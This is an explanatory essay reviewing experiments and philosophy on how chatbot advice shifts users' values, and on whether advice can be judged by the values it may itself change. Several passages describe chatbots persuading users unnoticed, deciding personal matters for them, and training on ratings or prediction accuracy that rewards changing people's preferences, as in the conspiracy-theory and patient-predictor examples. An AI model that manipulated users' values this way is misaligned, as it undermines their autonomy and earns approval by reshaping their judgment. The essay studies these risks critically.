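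Participants had no AI help with the first dilemma or the third. For the second, the researchers randomly assigned 150 of them to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. In a prompt that named no values, the researchers described the chatbot as a "thinking partner" and instructed it not to argue for any values, recommend an action or settle the dilemma. Every conversation opened with the same question about the main things worth weighing. Participants then wrote freely, and could move on after five messages or ten minutes. The other 50 participants, the control group, read a fixed text of about 350 words on the same screen, under the same "thinking partner" label. The text combined outputs from the three models and restated considerations already in the dilemma.

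After writing each piece of advice, participants rated how similar they were to 19 described people, on a scale from 1 to 6, with new descriptions each time. The researchers calculated a score for personal focus:

(4*O* + 3*S*) / 7 − (*C* + *T*) / 2.

*O* is the average rating for openness to change, *S* for self-enhancement (achievement and power), *C* for conservation (such as security and tradition) and *T* for self-transcendence (concern for others). A score above zero means a person currently gives more weight to personal interests than to social ones. Rating everything highly does not raise the score, because an extra point on every answer raises both halves equally.

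Each chatbot's effect is the change in its group's score from the first dilemma to the second, minus the change in the control group's score. The effect was 0.43 points for ChatGPT, 0.38 for Claude and 0.31 for Gemini, all towards personal focus, which is 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a shift of that size would move a person from the middle of the group to between the 64th and 70th percentiles. The differences between the three models could easily be due to chance.

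Most of the shift came from higher ratings for self-enhancement. Participants' uncorrected ratings for self-transcendence changed little, so they did not report caring much less about other people. But only three of the 19 descriptions measured self-enhancement each time, so much of the result depends on a few answers.

By the third dilemma, the effects had shrunk to between −0.06 and 0.08, and none was statistically significant. Scores in the chatbot groups had fallen by 0.20 to 0.27 points but had not quite returned to where they started. The score in the control group, which had never chatted, had risen by 0.11.

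The control group also read AI-written text, knew that it came from an AI system, wrote advice about the same dilemmas and filled in the same questionnaires, so these are unlikely to explain the difference. But people who chatted spent about 3.7 minutes longer on the second dilemma and had to put their thoughts into words. Ten minutes of thinking alone, or of talking to a friend, might have had the same effect. The chatbot, unlike the fixed text, could also raise new considerations. The experiment therefore measures the effect of the whole conversation and cannot separate the chatbot's contribution from that of the participants' extra thinking.

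It is also unclear why the shift went in this direction. Rahman and colleagues point to earlier research in which the major models expressed values typical of Western, educated and wealthy populations, which put relatively high weight on autonomy and achievement. This explanation is consistent with three companies' models moving people in the same direction. But the experiment did not vary the models' values, and participants may instead have sided more strongly with the person asking for help because they had thought about that person for longer.

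A shift on a questionnaire does not show that anyone would have decided differently. The researchers did not score which option participants recommended, so we don't know whether those who chatted were more likely to tell the Reddit user to take the job. The participants were also advising strangers and had nothing at stake. No formula converts 0.4 points on this scale into a change in *w*. If the woman's weight is close to the tipping point of 4/9, a small push towards achievement could change her decision, but if it is 0.2, the push would probably make no difference.

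Participants' written advice shared more words and ideas with their own chat than with another person's chat with the same model about the same dilemma, which shows that something carried over from the conversations. But neither the advice nor people's rankings of their values became noticeably more alike within a group. Participants' opinions of the chatbot did not predict how far their priorities moved, so they could not have judged its influence on them from how much they liked or trusted it.

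### A chatbot told to stay neutral

In explaining their design, Rahman and colleagues cite *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that a model can move people's preferences even when it is prompted to stay neutral. In that experiment, American adults rated how much the government should spend on defence, from 1 (substantially less) to 8 (substantially more), before and after exchanging at least six messages with one of three chatbots. One chatbot was prompted to persuade people that spending should be cut, another to persuade them that it should be raised, and the third to stay balanced.

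| Chatbot | Participants | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Argued for cuts | 99 | −0.44 |
| Neutral | 122 | −0.25 |
| Argued for increases | 115 | +0.18 |

The neutral group did move a quarter of a point towards lower spending. By a rough calculation from the published averages, that is about two and a half times the standard error. It would pass the usual significance threshold for a single test, but not the stricter one that Wise and colleagues applied because they were running several. They also had no group that answered twice without chatting, and people may change an answer simply because someone asks again. So the experiment is only weak evidence that neutral conversations shift preferences.

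One conservative in the neutral group lowered their answer from 7 to 5, explaining that education and public health were important too. A conversation can have this effect even if the chatbot is unbiased. Much as query theory would predict, talking about a budget brings other uses of the money to mind, and a person who had thought only about defence may then want something different. Whether that change is a distortion or an improvement depends on whether the person would stand by the new consideration afterwards.

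Wise and colleagues present their main result as evidence that framing alone can change people's preferences. However, preferences also shifted in the neutral group, which complicates this interpretation. The chatbot that argued for cuts did not have a significantly larger effect than the neutral one (*p* = 0.41), and only the one that argued for increases clearly differed from it. The prompts also went beyond framing by explicitly instructing the two partisan chatbots to convince the user.

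Both of those chatbots appealed to fiscal conservatism, one to recommend smaller deficits and the other to defend essential spending against excessive cuts. In Park and colleagues' experiment, too, an advisor could use a person's leading value to argue for either option. If a voter's values record shows only that she is careful with public money, she cannot use the value-consistency test to decide which of the two chatbots to follow.

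The researchers also report a backfire effect, in which people whose values clashed with the chatbot's message became more committed to their original view. Such resistance would limit what advisors can do, but the evidence for it is thin. The researchers count over half of the liberals who talked to the chatbot arguing for more spending as having resisted it. But 52 per cent of these liberals kept the same answer, which does not show that they became more committed to it. Another 37 per cent moved towards more spending, and only 11 per cent moved the other way. The figures do at least show that many people with a definite political position keep it through a short conversation.

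### Advice that takes a side

Chatbots that argue for an answer have a clearer effect on users' judgments. Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl reported in 2023 that ChatGPT gave inconsistent advice on moral dilemmas, and that users' judgments moved towards whichever position it took. Their study dates from ChatGPT's first months and did not establish how long such changes last.

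Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, followed 53 people for two weeks. The participants, recruited through the University of Hong Kong, rated how immoral eight acts were on a scale from 1 to 9. In one, a manager promotes a relative who does her job badly. After rating each act, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. In four of the eight conversations, the chatbot tried to change the rating, arguing for leniency if it was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. In the other four, it chatted about something unrelated, such as whether the participant preferred dogs or cats.

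| Conversation | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Unrelated topic (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Both kinds of persuasion worked, and the changes were still there two weeks later. Teng and colleagues say the effect grew over that time, but the further change after the first day was not statistically significant in either direction.

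Some ratings might have moved towards the middle of the scale without any persuasion. The chatbot always argued for making high ratings lower and low ratings higher, but unusually high or low ratings tend to be followed by more moderate ones anyway. A participant who had 13 seconds to judge an act and chose 8 might choose 7 next time regardless. The unrelated conversations are a weak check on this, because their average combines high and low ratings, which would drift in opposite directions and cancel out. The researchers report that further analyses rule this explanation out. It would still have been safer to randomize the direction of the argument for every rating, as they did only for ratings of exactly 5.

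The last row of the table covers a chat about pets, so it doesn't show whether a neutral conversation about the dilemma itself would leave people's values alone. Someone asking for advice would get that second kind of conversation. Teng and colleagues therefore do not contradict Rahman and colleagues, whose chatbots discussed the question at hand without taking a side.

The two experiments differ on how long the effects last, perhaps because they measured different things. Teng and colleagues asked for a second and third verdict on the same eight acts, so a participant who had talked herself into thinking the manager's favouritism was forgivable could remember that conclusion and repeat it. Rahman and colleagues presented a new dilemma each time, then asked different questions about what kind of person the participant is. In the value-consistency test's terms, the Hong Kong ratings are closer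 to preferences than to values, despite the paper's title. Even ratings of how much punishment the same people deserved showed no consistent change. A conversation might therefore leave someone with an opinion about one decision that outlasts the priorities behind it.

Participants found the persuasive chatbot about as likeable and convincing as the one that talked about pets. Teng and colleagues conclude that people were unaware of the influence. That may be right, but the similar ratings are only indirect evidence, because a person can notice that a chatbot is arguing with her and still find it pleasant.

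### Advice over several days

The people in Luettgau and colleagues' study reported following a chatbot's personal advice after a single conversation. *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, examined what happens when such conversations continue and whether it matters how much the system knows about the person.

In the study, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. For one group, the chatbot started afresh each day; for another, it had summaries of the earlier conversations; for the third, it had a profile drawn from a long questionnaire about the person's life, personality and habits. In most respects, personalisation did not make the chatbot much more influential. It had no significant effect on how close people felt to the chatbot, how much they regretted what they had shared or decided, or how many impossible suggestions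 they accepted from it in a separate task.

Personalisation initially made people less willing to take the advice, by about 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations after the first conversation. The researchers suggest that a chatbot that already seems to know you can feel intrusive. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the group with conversation summaries showed the same reluctance on the first day, when there were no earlier conversations to summarise. That group's chatbot differed from the unpersonalised one only in its instructions on how to tailor replies, so the instructions themselves may have put people off.

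Willingness to take advice then rose in all three groups, by roughly 0.08 standard deviations with each further day. It rose fastest in the questionnaire group, which had closed about half of its gap by the fifth day. People also came to see the chatbot as closer, more competent and more useful. Over five days, repeated use mattered more than personal information. But the effects were small, and because every group talked to a chatbot, the study cannot show how people's attitudes would have changed without one. It also did not measure anyone's values. Still, if people do become more receptive to advice with use, experiments with a single conversation may understate an advisor's influence on someone who consults it every day.

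After the five days, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend, an acquaintance or an expert. In the groups without a questionnaire profile, participants had also become less comfortable asking other people. This could matter for the woman with the job offer, even if each conversation affects her only slightly. A friend who has known her for years may remember how unhappy she was the last time she lived far from her partner, but a chatbot can take this into account only if she mentions it.

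In a 2026 experiment by Landes and colleagues, which *Tailored to you* also describes, participants rarely adopted a chatbot's moral advice when it came with bad reasons. This is reassuring about careless advice, but less so about an advisor that can give good reasons for either option. Someone whose weight is near the tipping point could hear a sound argument for moving in one conversation and for staying in another.

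### Words written for the user

Users often ask chatbots to write for them, and the text may express a view they hold only vaguely, or not at all. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known early experiment on this. The researchers asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them a writing assistant set up to favour one side. Independent judges found the assistant's slant in the posts, and it also appeared in the writers' own answers to a survey afterwards.

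The assistant in that experiment used the older GPT-3 generation of models, but a 2026 follow-up by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, found similar shifts on other social issues. Most participants did not notice the influence, and warning them about it did not reduce it, which suggests that disclosure may be a weak safeguard. Suggestions changed attitudes more when they appeared as people wrote than when people read them as fixed text. This last result fits the difference that Rahman and colleagues found between chatting and reading, though in their experiment the chatbot took no side and the participants did all the writing.

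A plausible reason is that people treat what they have written as evidence of what they think. In the Swedish choice blindness experiments, participants who gave arguments for an opinion they had never held moved further towards it than those who only accepted it. Similarly, a person who changes two words of a chatbot's draft and sends a warm, decisive email accepting a job may find it harder to see herself as having been undecided. No experiment described here has tested this with a decision of that size, and writing a post about social media commits a person to very little.

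In laboratory experiments, researchers choose the model's slant. *IssueBench* (2025) measured the slants that ordinary models already have. It combined 3,916 templates from real requests for writing help with 212 political issues, each framed in three ways, to make almost 2.5 million prompts. The models tested showed very similar biases on the vast majority of the issues. The benchmark doesn't measure how readers respond to what the models write, and political essays differ from advice on private decisions. But the results cast doubt on asking a second chatbot as a precaution. If the woman asked one to draft her reasons for moving or staying, and it agreed with the first, the agreement might reflect a bias they share.

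### Users who hand over the judgment

Experiments cannot show how often people let a chatbot form their judgments in ordinary use. Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, using automated analysis so that nobody read the conversations. Their definition of disempowerment covers inaccurate beliefs, value judgments that are not authentic to a person's values, and actions that depart from those values.

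They illustrate the differences with someone who is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI system might falsely convince him that the forest is degraded scrubland. It might press him into the view that economic needs come before nature, although he doesn't really think so. Or he may care about the forest and know the facts, but be short of time and submit a public comment drafted by the system that doesn't express his position.

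The second of these comes closest to the worry about constructed preferences. It is also the hardest to detect, because calling a judgment inauthentic requires knowing what the person valued apart from the conversation. Sharma and colleagues hold that people have to discover their values for themselves, which makes it even harder to say what a conversation has displaced. Researchers can seldom tell from a transcript whether a judgment was inauthentic or what the person did next, so the study mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. For value judgments, that potential exists when a user delegates a moral question to the chatbot, and for actions, it exists when the user leaves the chatbot a decision or task that depends on personal values.

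The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, and severe risks to value judgments and actions were rarer still. Rates were considerably higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health, where people are also more likely to ask questions with no single correct answer. In some of these conversations, the chatbot called a partner or relative "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user what to do about the relationship without asking what the user wanted from it. In others, over 50 to 100 exchanges or more, it wrote romantic messages with emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait before sending them. Users appeared to send these messages almost unchanged and return immediately for the next one.

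These rates could be too high or too low as a measure of influence on values. Someone who has thought carefully about a break-up and only wants help with the wording may look much like someone who has handed over the whole decision. But the conversations in Rahman and colleagues' experiment, which changed participants' priorities, would probably not have counted because the chatbot left the judgment to the participants.

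Some direct evidence of harm comes from users who sent messages the chatbot had drafted, then returned to it and expressed regret, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". These cases are informative because the users themselves recognised that the messages didn't fit their values, but a person whose values had shifted along with the message would have had no reason to complain.

Sharma and colleagues also examined conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose over the period, but the cause is uncertain because the kinds of people who leave ratings may also have changed. Users gave these conversations a thumbs up more often than average. People who rate conversations are not typical users, however, and they usually do so before they can know how the advice turned out. The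 high ratings may mean that users prefer flattering or decisive answers in the short term, or that many sincerely want someone else to decide. Companies have long used human ratings to train their models, and in either case a model trained on these ratings would learn to make more of users' judgments for them.

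## Why the test can become circular or give no answer

If advice can change what a person says she values, checking the advice against her values may partly mean checking it against itself. Economists and legal scholars ran into this problem in a debate about *nudges*, which steer people's choices without removing any options. In their 2008 book *Nudge*, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein's *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (2017) describes a patient for whom this standard does not give a single answer. Thomas is seriously ill and unsure whether to have an operation. His doctor advises him to have it, stressing how much he has to lose if he refuses, and Thomas agrees. If the doctor had instead advised against it, stressing how much he had to lose by having it, Thomas would have agreed to that too, and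 he would be content either way.

Sunstein thinks that choosing between the two worlds requires some direct inquiry into Thomas's welfare. The value-consistency test has the same difficulty, but Thomas's case combines several problems with different causes.

### The argument step by step

1. On some questions, good advice is advice that fits the person's values.
2. To check the fit, someone needs a values record. If the options trade one thing she cares about against another, the record has to imply a trade-off weight.
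3. Some people who face such questions have no settled weight, or only a range that includes the point where the answer changes.
4. For these people, the weight in the record depends on how and when someone asks, and on what advisors have already said.
5. The test does not specify which way of asking, which moment or which history of advice to use.
6. So the test can give these people opposite verdicts on the same advice, and the advice can help determine which verdict they get.

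Step 3 is the easiest to dispute, because preference reversals show only that people report different weights in different tasks. But the argument can hold without it. If the woman with the job offer has a settled weight that nobody can measure reliably, the record will still vary with the question and the advice, and the test relies only on the record.

The argument covers three ways the test can fail. It gives *no answer* when different elicitations produce different records and nothing ranks the elicitations. It is *circular* when the advice changes the record that someone then uses to approve that advice. It is *order-dependent* when the same person ends up with different values depending on which advice she heard first.

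### No answer

The test may give no answer even before anyone advises the woman, because her replies may favour moving when she fills in a missing score and staying when she simply has to choose. To find out which method is more accurate, a researcher would have to compare both results with the weight she really gives each consideration, and the only way to learn that is to ask her again by some other method. Agreement between two methods would be encouraging, but they might share a bias. In the Dutch cancer trial, for example, the conjoint exercise and the final question may have agreed because they were so alike.

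Sometimes even a perfect method would find no ranking. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that two options can be *on a par*, meaning that neither is better but they are not equally good. *AI-assisted rational decision-making* (Villiger, 2026) gives the example of someone choosing between becoming a doctor, which represents helping others, and a philosopher, which represents the pursuit of truth. Her reasons may favour neither career, yet tossing a coin would seem wrong. On Chang's view, the person choosing can commit to one career and so give herself a new reason to choose it.

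Not all philosophers accept parity. Some attribute hard choices to ignorance of relevant facts, others to vague concepts or to values that cannot be compared. If ignorance explains them, the test has a right answer that someone could in principle find, but on the other accounts it may have none.

A commitment also makes a person's behaviour a misleading guide to her values. If tennis and football are on a par for someone and she commits to tennis, she will keep choosing tennis, just as she would if she had always preferred it. An AI system that inferred her values from her behaviour could not distinguish the two cases. Villiger worries that such systems will treat open questions as settled, and so overlook the cases in which people should decide for themselves. He expects this to matter most in life-changing decisions, where fundamental values often conflict.

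In other decisions, people cannot tell how much they would value one of the options. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people who have never had a child cannot know what having one would be like for them, and that becoming a parent may also change what they value. Paul and Sunstein (2025) conclude in *As Judged by Themselves* that the "as judged by themselves" standard has no unique solution for such decisions, since people might be happy whichever option they choose.

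An AI system might try to estimate the missing score from a person's diary, her messages and the number of baby videos she watches. According to Villiger, these data don't cover her own experience of parenthood, and the data about parenthood come from other people. To connect the two kinds of data, the system has to assume something like "the more baby videos people watch, the more they will value being parents". Its prediction could still be useful, as the testimony of similar people can be, but it would not be a record of her own values.

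### Before, after and without the advice

When advice has changed a person's values, "her own values" can mean three things:

- *Before-advice values* are those in a record taken before the advisor says anything.
- *After-advice values* are those in a record taken once she has heard the advice.
- *No-advice values* are those she would have reported at the same later time if there had been no advisor.

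An advisor's opening questions count as part of what it says, so a chatbot that starts by asking the woman what matters to her can no longer record the values she had before its advice.

Suppose her *w* is 0.40 before she talks to a chatbot. Moving scores 3 + 6*w* and staying scores 7 − 3*w*, so staying wins by 5.8 to 5.4. Over an evening, the chatbot urges her to take the job and dwells on her career. She learns nothing new about either option, but by the end her *w* is 0.50, and moving wins by 6.0 to 5.5.

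No-advice values are harder to pin down, because she would not have stood still without the chatbot. She might have gone for a walk, talked to her partner or reread the job offer. Perhaps *w* would have drifted to 0.42, or perhaps to 0.47:

| Reading of her values | *w* | Moving | Staying | Advice to move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the advice | 0.40 | 5.4 | 5.8 | Fails |
| After the advice | 0.50 | 6.0 | 5.5 | Passes |
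| Without advice, if she drifts a little | 0.42 | 5.5 | 5.7 | Fails |
| Without advice, if she drifts further | 0.47 | 5.8 | 5.6 | Passes |

Nobody can observe what one person's values would have been without advice she has already heard. Researchers can use a control group to estimate the average effect of a conversation, as Rahman and colleagues did. But they cannot tell from an average effect of 0.05 whether this woman would have ended up at 0.42 or 0.47 without the advice.

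### Opposite advice that passes

Using after-advice values makes the test circular, although they are attractive because they belong to the person who is about to act and has heard all the advice. Either of two advisors might talk to the woman when her *w* is 0.40. One urges her to move and raises *w* to 0.50, where her values favour moving. The other urges her to stay and leaves *w* at 0.40, where her values favour staying. Both advisors pass the test, even though they give opposite recommendations.

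How often this can happen depends on how far advice can shift the weight. Suppose an advisor can shift *w* by up to 0.10 in either direction. Advice to move can then pass the test for anyone who starts above about 0.34, and advice to stay can pass for anyone who starts below about 0.54. Either recommendation can pass for someone who starts between those figures. Outside that range, only one can pass, so the test still works. For example, if the woman starts at 0.20 and the chatbot raises her weight to 0.30, staying still scores higher, 6.1 to 4.8, so advice to move fails even after the largest possible shift.

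Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) define this kind of situation more generally in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, which is about how to train AI systems for people whose preferences change. They call a problem *normatively ambiguous* if no single way of behaving is best under all the preferences the person could come to have. The woman's decision is ambiguous in this sense if an advisor could lead her to a weight either above or below 4/9.

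Sunstein defends the test with a related point. He describes Gretchen, who enjoys high-calorie lunches until her employer moves the salads to the front of the cafeteria. She then chooses salad and enjoys that. If she had disliked the salad, the new layout would have failed the test by her own judgment. The test therefore rules out some options, even when more than one passes.

But the after-advice test is weakest when influence is most worrying. It never counts someone whom an advisor has fully persuaded as over-relying, because her recorded values have changed along with her decision. The test can find over-reliance only if the persuasion was incomplete, for example if she accepts the job but still gives her relationship enough weight to favour staying. So a more persuasive advisor would appear to cause less over-reliance.

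In a 2018 reply to Sunstein, Sugden explains why Thomas's contentment cannot guide his doctor. Thomas thinks about the operation the way the doctor presented it, so his judgment depends on that presentation and cannot determine which presentation the doctor should have used.

Using the values she recorded before the advice removes this circularity, since the advice cannot have changed that record. It does not help if two ways of asking about her values gave conflicting answers from the start, and it leaves out anything worthwhile she has learned since.

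### Which advice came first

Sugden also doubts that Thomas would stay content. Shortly before the operation, Thomas might look at a medical website that stresses the risks and wish he had refused. If he had read the website first and seen the doctor afterwards, he might have gone into the operating theatre without regrets.

To see how order can matter, suppose the woman talks to two advisors. One dwells on her career and pulls *w* towards 0.6, while the other dwells on her relationship and pulls it towards 0.3. Tufano's simple model of drifting prices can describe this if each conversation moves her part of the way towards the advisor's figure:

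new *w* = old *w* + *k* × (advisor's figure − old *w*).

She starts at 0.40. If *k* is 0.5 each time, the later conversation decides whether she moves. If she hears about her career first, she rises to 0.50 and then falls back to 0.40, so she stays. If she hears about her relationship first, she falls to 0.35 and then rises to 0.475, so she moves.

The earlier conversation might instead count for more, as query theory and the experiments on arbitrary prices suggest. If *k* is 0.5 for the earlier conversation and 0.2 for the later one, the results are reversed:

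| | Career first | Relationship first |
|---|---|---|
| Both conversations count equally | *w* = 0.40, stay | *w* = 0.475, move |
| The earlier conversation counts for more | *w* = 0.46, move | *w* = 0.40, stay |

She hears the same two advisors in full in every case, so one-sided advice is not the cause. Even if people ask a second chatbot to argue the other side, their decision may still depend on which side they asked for first. She also has a definite weight at the end of each sequence, so a researcher who saw only that weight would not know that anything had gone wrong.

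Survey researchers have long known that the order of questions affects the answers. Kanwal and Tran mention mathematical models of this effect in which each question changes the person's state, so asking A and then B produces a different result from asking B and then A. None of the chatbot experiments described so far varied the order of opposing advice, so we can't tell from them how large the effect would be. The shifts that Rahman and colleagues measured had largely faded by the next dilemma. If that is typical, waiting a few days between the last conversation and the decision may remove much of the problem.

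### Fixed values and hidden preferences

A defender of the test could reply that broad values change slowly, even if preferences can change in an evening. This reply works when one value is enough to settle the choice, as it would be if the woman had long ago ruled out putting a job before her relationship.

Commitments can also protect the test. Kanwal and Tran place a layer of identity between practical goals and abstract values. This layer includes plans and standards that people hold on to because of who they take themselves to be. A woman who sees herself as someone who keeps promises, and who has promised her partner not to move again, has less left to construct than someone who only values loyalty.

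But in a close decision, the verdict can change while a person's values stay the same. The woman can rank her relationship first whether *w* is 0.40 or 0.47. Stable values therefore make the three failures less common, but don't eliminate them from the decisions people are most likely to want advice about.

Another reply is that people do have true preferences, and mistakes and biases only hide them. Sunstein gives several convincing examples. Luke wants to take his heart medication but forgets, so his doctor sends him text messages. Edna has long meant to join her university's pension plan and is glad when the university enrols her automatically. Their wishes are the same before and after the nudge, so the test gives the same answer whichever record it uses.

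Sunstein thinks the same holds for many people with self-control problems, who want to smoke or drink less and welcome help. When he asked about 200 people online whether they had any issue of self-control, 70 per cent said yes. Sugden objects that the question set a very low bar and began by telling people that many others believe they have such an issue, which is itself a nudge and may have influenced their answers. He would rather see how many people use tools that restrain them, such as a "panic button" that locks gamblers out of their own accounts. At one British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, the button locked about 3,000 accounts a week.

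For cases like Thomas's, Sugden rejects the idea of a hidden true preference. That idea assumes an inner rational agent with stable preferences, inside a shell that makes errors, and he argues that psychology does not support the existence of such an agent. Gretchen enjoys both meals and makes no error in the cafeteria, so there is no mistake to correct that would reveal which one she truly prefers.

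The reply works when someone can identify the mistake without first knowing the right answer. Luke's forgetting is a mistake by his own account, and so is an error in arithmetic. But if the woman says 0.40 in one conversation and 0.50 in another, nothing identifies either figure as the mistake. She may still have a true weight different from both, and asking her in several ways might reveal it, but a defender would have to show that she has one.

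### Changing one's mind for a good reason

Good advice should often change what a person wants. Sunstein gives the example of Jonathan, who used to enjoy talking on the phone while driving. He stopped after seeing vivid warnings and now cannot imagine why anyone would do it. A test that used only the values he held before seeing the warnings would count the warnings as bad advice.

This objection is right about facts. A new fact about the options should change their scores, and it can change the decision without affecting the weight. In the job example, suppose the chatbot points out that the woman's present employer has announced that it will close her department, which she had missed. The career score for staying falls from 4 to 2, and its total becomes 7 − 5*w*. With *w* still at 0.40, staying now scores 5.0 and moving scores 5.4, so her values favour moving even though she cares no more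 about her career than before.

A fairer test would therefore apply her before-advice weight to everything she knows after the advice. This allows an advisor to correct her beliefs as much as the evidence warrants. But the advisor also chooses which facts to mention. If the chatbot looks up five accurate facts about her career prospects and none about how couples cope with distance, the result may be one-sided even if each change in the scores is justified.

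Some experiences also change the weight itself, and for good reason. Jonathan may have learned from the warnings how likely a crash was, or he may have already known and started to take it seriously because of them. Carroll and colleagues show why we cannot tell improvement from manipulation by the numbers. In their example, an AI system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob does not want this beforehand, but afterwards he would want more. They point out that the same mathematics can describe a different story in which the influence seems desirable. Likewise, a rise in *w* from 0.40 to 0.50 looks the same whether a chatbot flattered the woman or reminded her of an ambition she had given up too easily.

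A decision that passes the test circularly may still be a good one. Villiger thinks that a person whose options are on a par may legitimately adopt a reason she finds in a chatbot's text, as long as she recognises it as a reason for herself. Someone who commits to whatever the chatbot says does not meet this condition. Both people pass the after-advice test because both now want what the chatbot recommended. Telling them apart would require looking at how each came to want it.

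### Human advisors

Thomas's advisor is a human doctor, and friends, parents and salespeople also influence the values people later use to judge their advice. Villiger cites two studies as preliminary evidence that ChatGPT can influence decisions as much as a human expert does, which suggests that its influence is not unprecedented.

This is a good reply to anyone who concludes that the woman should ask a friend instead of a chatbot, but it does not fix the test. If two doctors could each persuade Thomas and each pass, the test also fails for medical advice. Nobody noticed earlier because few people evaluate doctors this way.

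Human advisors may still differ from one another more than chatbots do. If the woman asks her sister, a colleague and an old friend, their biases may partly cancel out. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, chatbots from three companies all moved people in the same direction. Friends can share a bias too, especially if they all know her from work, so the difference between human advisors and chatbots here is one of degree. The two may differ more deeply in what they gain by changing someone's mind.

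### Predictors that change what they predict

In *Predicting and Preferring* (2023), the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin examines a proposal to use AI for patients who are too ill to say what treatment they want. A *patient preference predictor* would estimate each patient's wishes from data, and doctors would take the estimate into account. Designers would judge the system by its accuracy, meaning how closely its predictions match what patients want. Sharadin points out that a system can become more accurate either by improving its predictions or by changing the world to fit them. Ordinary training rewards accuracy achieved in either way.

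A prediction about a person can affect her if she hears it, which is an example of what machine learning researchers call *performative prediction*. Being told that she prefers something, for instance, may make her somewhat more likely to prefer it. Sharadin's real-world example is the recommendation system that picks the next song or video. It shows a user more of what it predicts she will like, and because familiarity tends to increase liking, its prediction becomes more accurate.

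Suppose 60 out of 100 people in the woman's position would choose to stay if left alone. A system that predicts "stay" for everyone, and whose predictions nobody sees, is right 60 times. Another system tells all 100 that they would prefer to move, and persuades 30 of the 60 to do so. It is right 70 times, counting the 40 who would have moved anyway and the 30 it persuaded. Anyone comparing the two scores would choose the second system, even though it predicted less accurately what these people would have chosen if left alone.

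Sharadin objects to changing people's preferences to make a predictor more accurate. He imagines a doctor whose computer model has predicted that a patient wants radiotherapy. When she says she prefers surgery, the doctor offers her gruesome pictures of surgical accidents, because her answer is lowering the model's accuracy score. Sharadin does not object to every influence on preferences, since a prediction that people hear will probably affect them. Doctors may also have good reason to change a patient's mind, for example when she refuses a blood transfusion she needs.

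A hospital can make sure that a human doctor gains nothing from the model's score. Sharadin argues that researchers had no comparable way to make sure that a trained model lacked the incentive, and he would block trials with patients until they did. His argument identifies an incentive but gives no example of a predictor acting on it. The argument applies more directly to a chatbot that talks to a user while she is making up her mind than to the patients for whom the proposal was meant, because an unconscious patient cannot hear the prediction.

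Carroll and colleagues show how training could reward influence even if nobody intends it. Suppose a system earns points at each step according to Bob's preferences at that moment. The first time it exposes him to conspiracy theories, it loses 100 points because he dislikes them. Once he believes them, each further exposure earns 100. Over three or more steps, the system scores best by converting him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommendation systems trained on clicks over time have roughly this kind of objective, and that many methods of training chatbots on human feedback have similar problems.

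### Which failures need an AI

None of the three failures requires an AI system. A paper questionnaire can leave a person without an answer if a ranking exercise and a weighted sum disagree and she has no settled weight. Circularity and dependence on order arise only if someone or something influences her before the record is complete, but that influence can come from a doctor, a leaflet or a set of sliders.

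Training can build this circularity into an AI advisor. A doctor may influence Thomas's values without meaning to, and gain nothing if Thomas is pleased with the outcome. Salespeople already have an incentive to change what customers want, but their employer can change how it pays them and can ask them what they are doing. A company that trains a chatbot on the ratings people give at the end of a conversation is judging the advice by what they think after receiving it. The chatbot can then earn a high rating from the woman either by recommending the option that suited her weight of 0.40 or by recommending the other one and moving her weight to 0.50.

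## Requiring advice to hold across several ways of asking

If a person's trade-off weight depends on how someone asks for it, one remedy is to ask in several ways and rely only on what the answers have in common. Advice then fits her values only if the advised option ranks first under every reasonable way of asking. When the answers conflict, nobody has to decide which one is true, but the test is inconclusive.

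### The unambiguous choice relation

Economists have a precise version of this rule. They normally infer what is better for a person from what she chooses, which is difficult if her choice changes with the wording. In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008; journal version 2009), Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed relying on the part of her choices that stays the same.

They describe a decision by the set of available options, *X*, and an *ancillary condition*, *d*. This is any feature of the situation that may affect her choice but should not count when someone else judges which option is better for her. Examples are a default, the way someone presents the options, or a random number she has just seen. Under the *unambiguous choice relation*, written P\*,

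*x* P\* *y* if she never chooses *y* in any admissible situation (*X*, *d*) that offers both *x* and *y*.

A single exception can leave two options unranked. Bernheim and Rangel imagine a man who picks strawberry jam whenever there is only one other flavour, but takes nothing when there are thirty. Taking nothing may be best for him, since he chose it from the full range, or the jam may be, since he chose it whenever the decision was simple. The relation ranks neither above the other, so it gives only a partial ranking, which leaves some comparisons open.

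The ranking can also have gaps in unexpected places. Suppose someone always picks *a* over *b* and *b* over *c*, and picks *a* when all three are available, but picks *c* when the only alternative is *a*. Then *a* ranks above *b* and *b* above *c*, but *a* and *c* remain unranked. Bernheim and Rangel prove that the ranking never contains a cycle, however erratic the choices, so a money pump cannot exploit anyone who follows it. If she picks an option under some admissible condition, nothing else available at the time ranks above it. No other ranking with this property orders more pairs of options.

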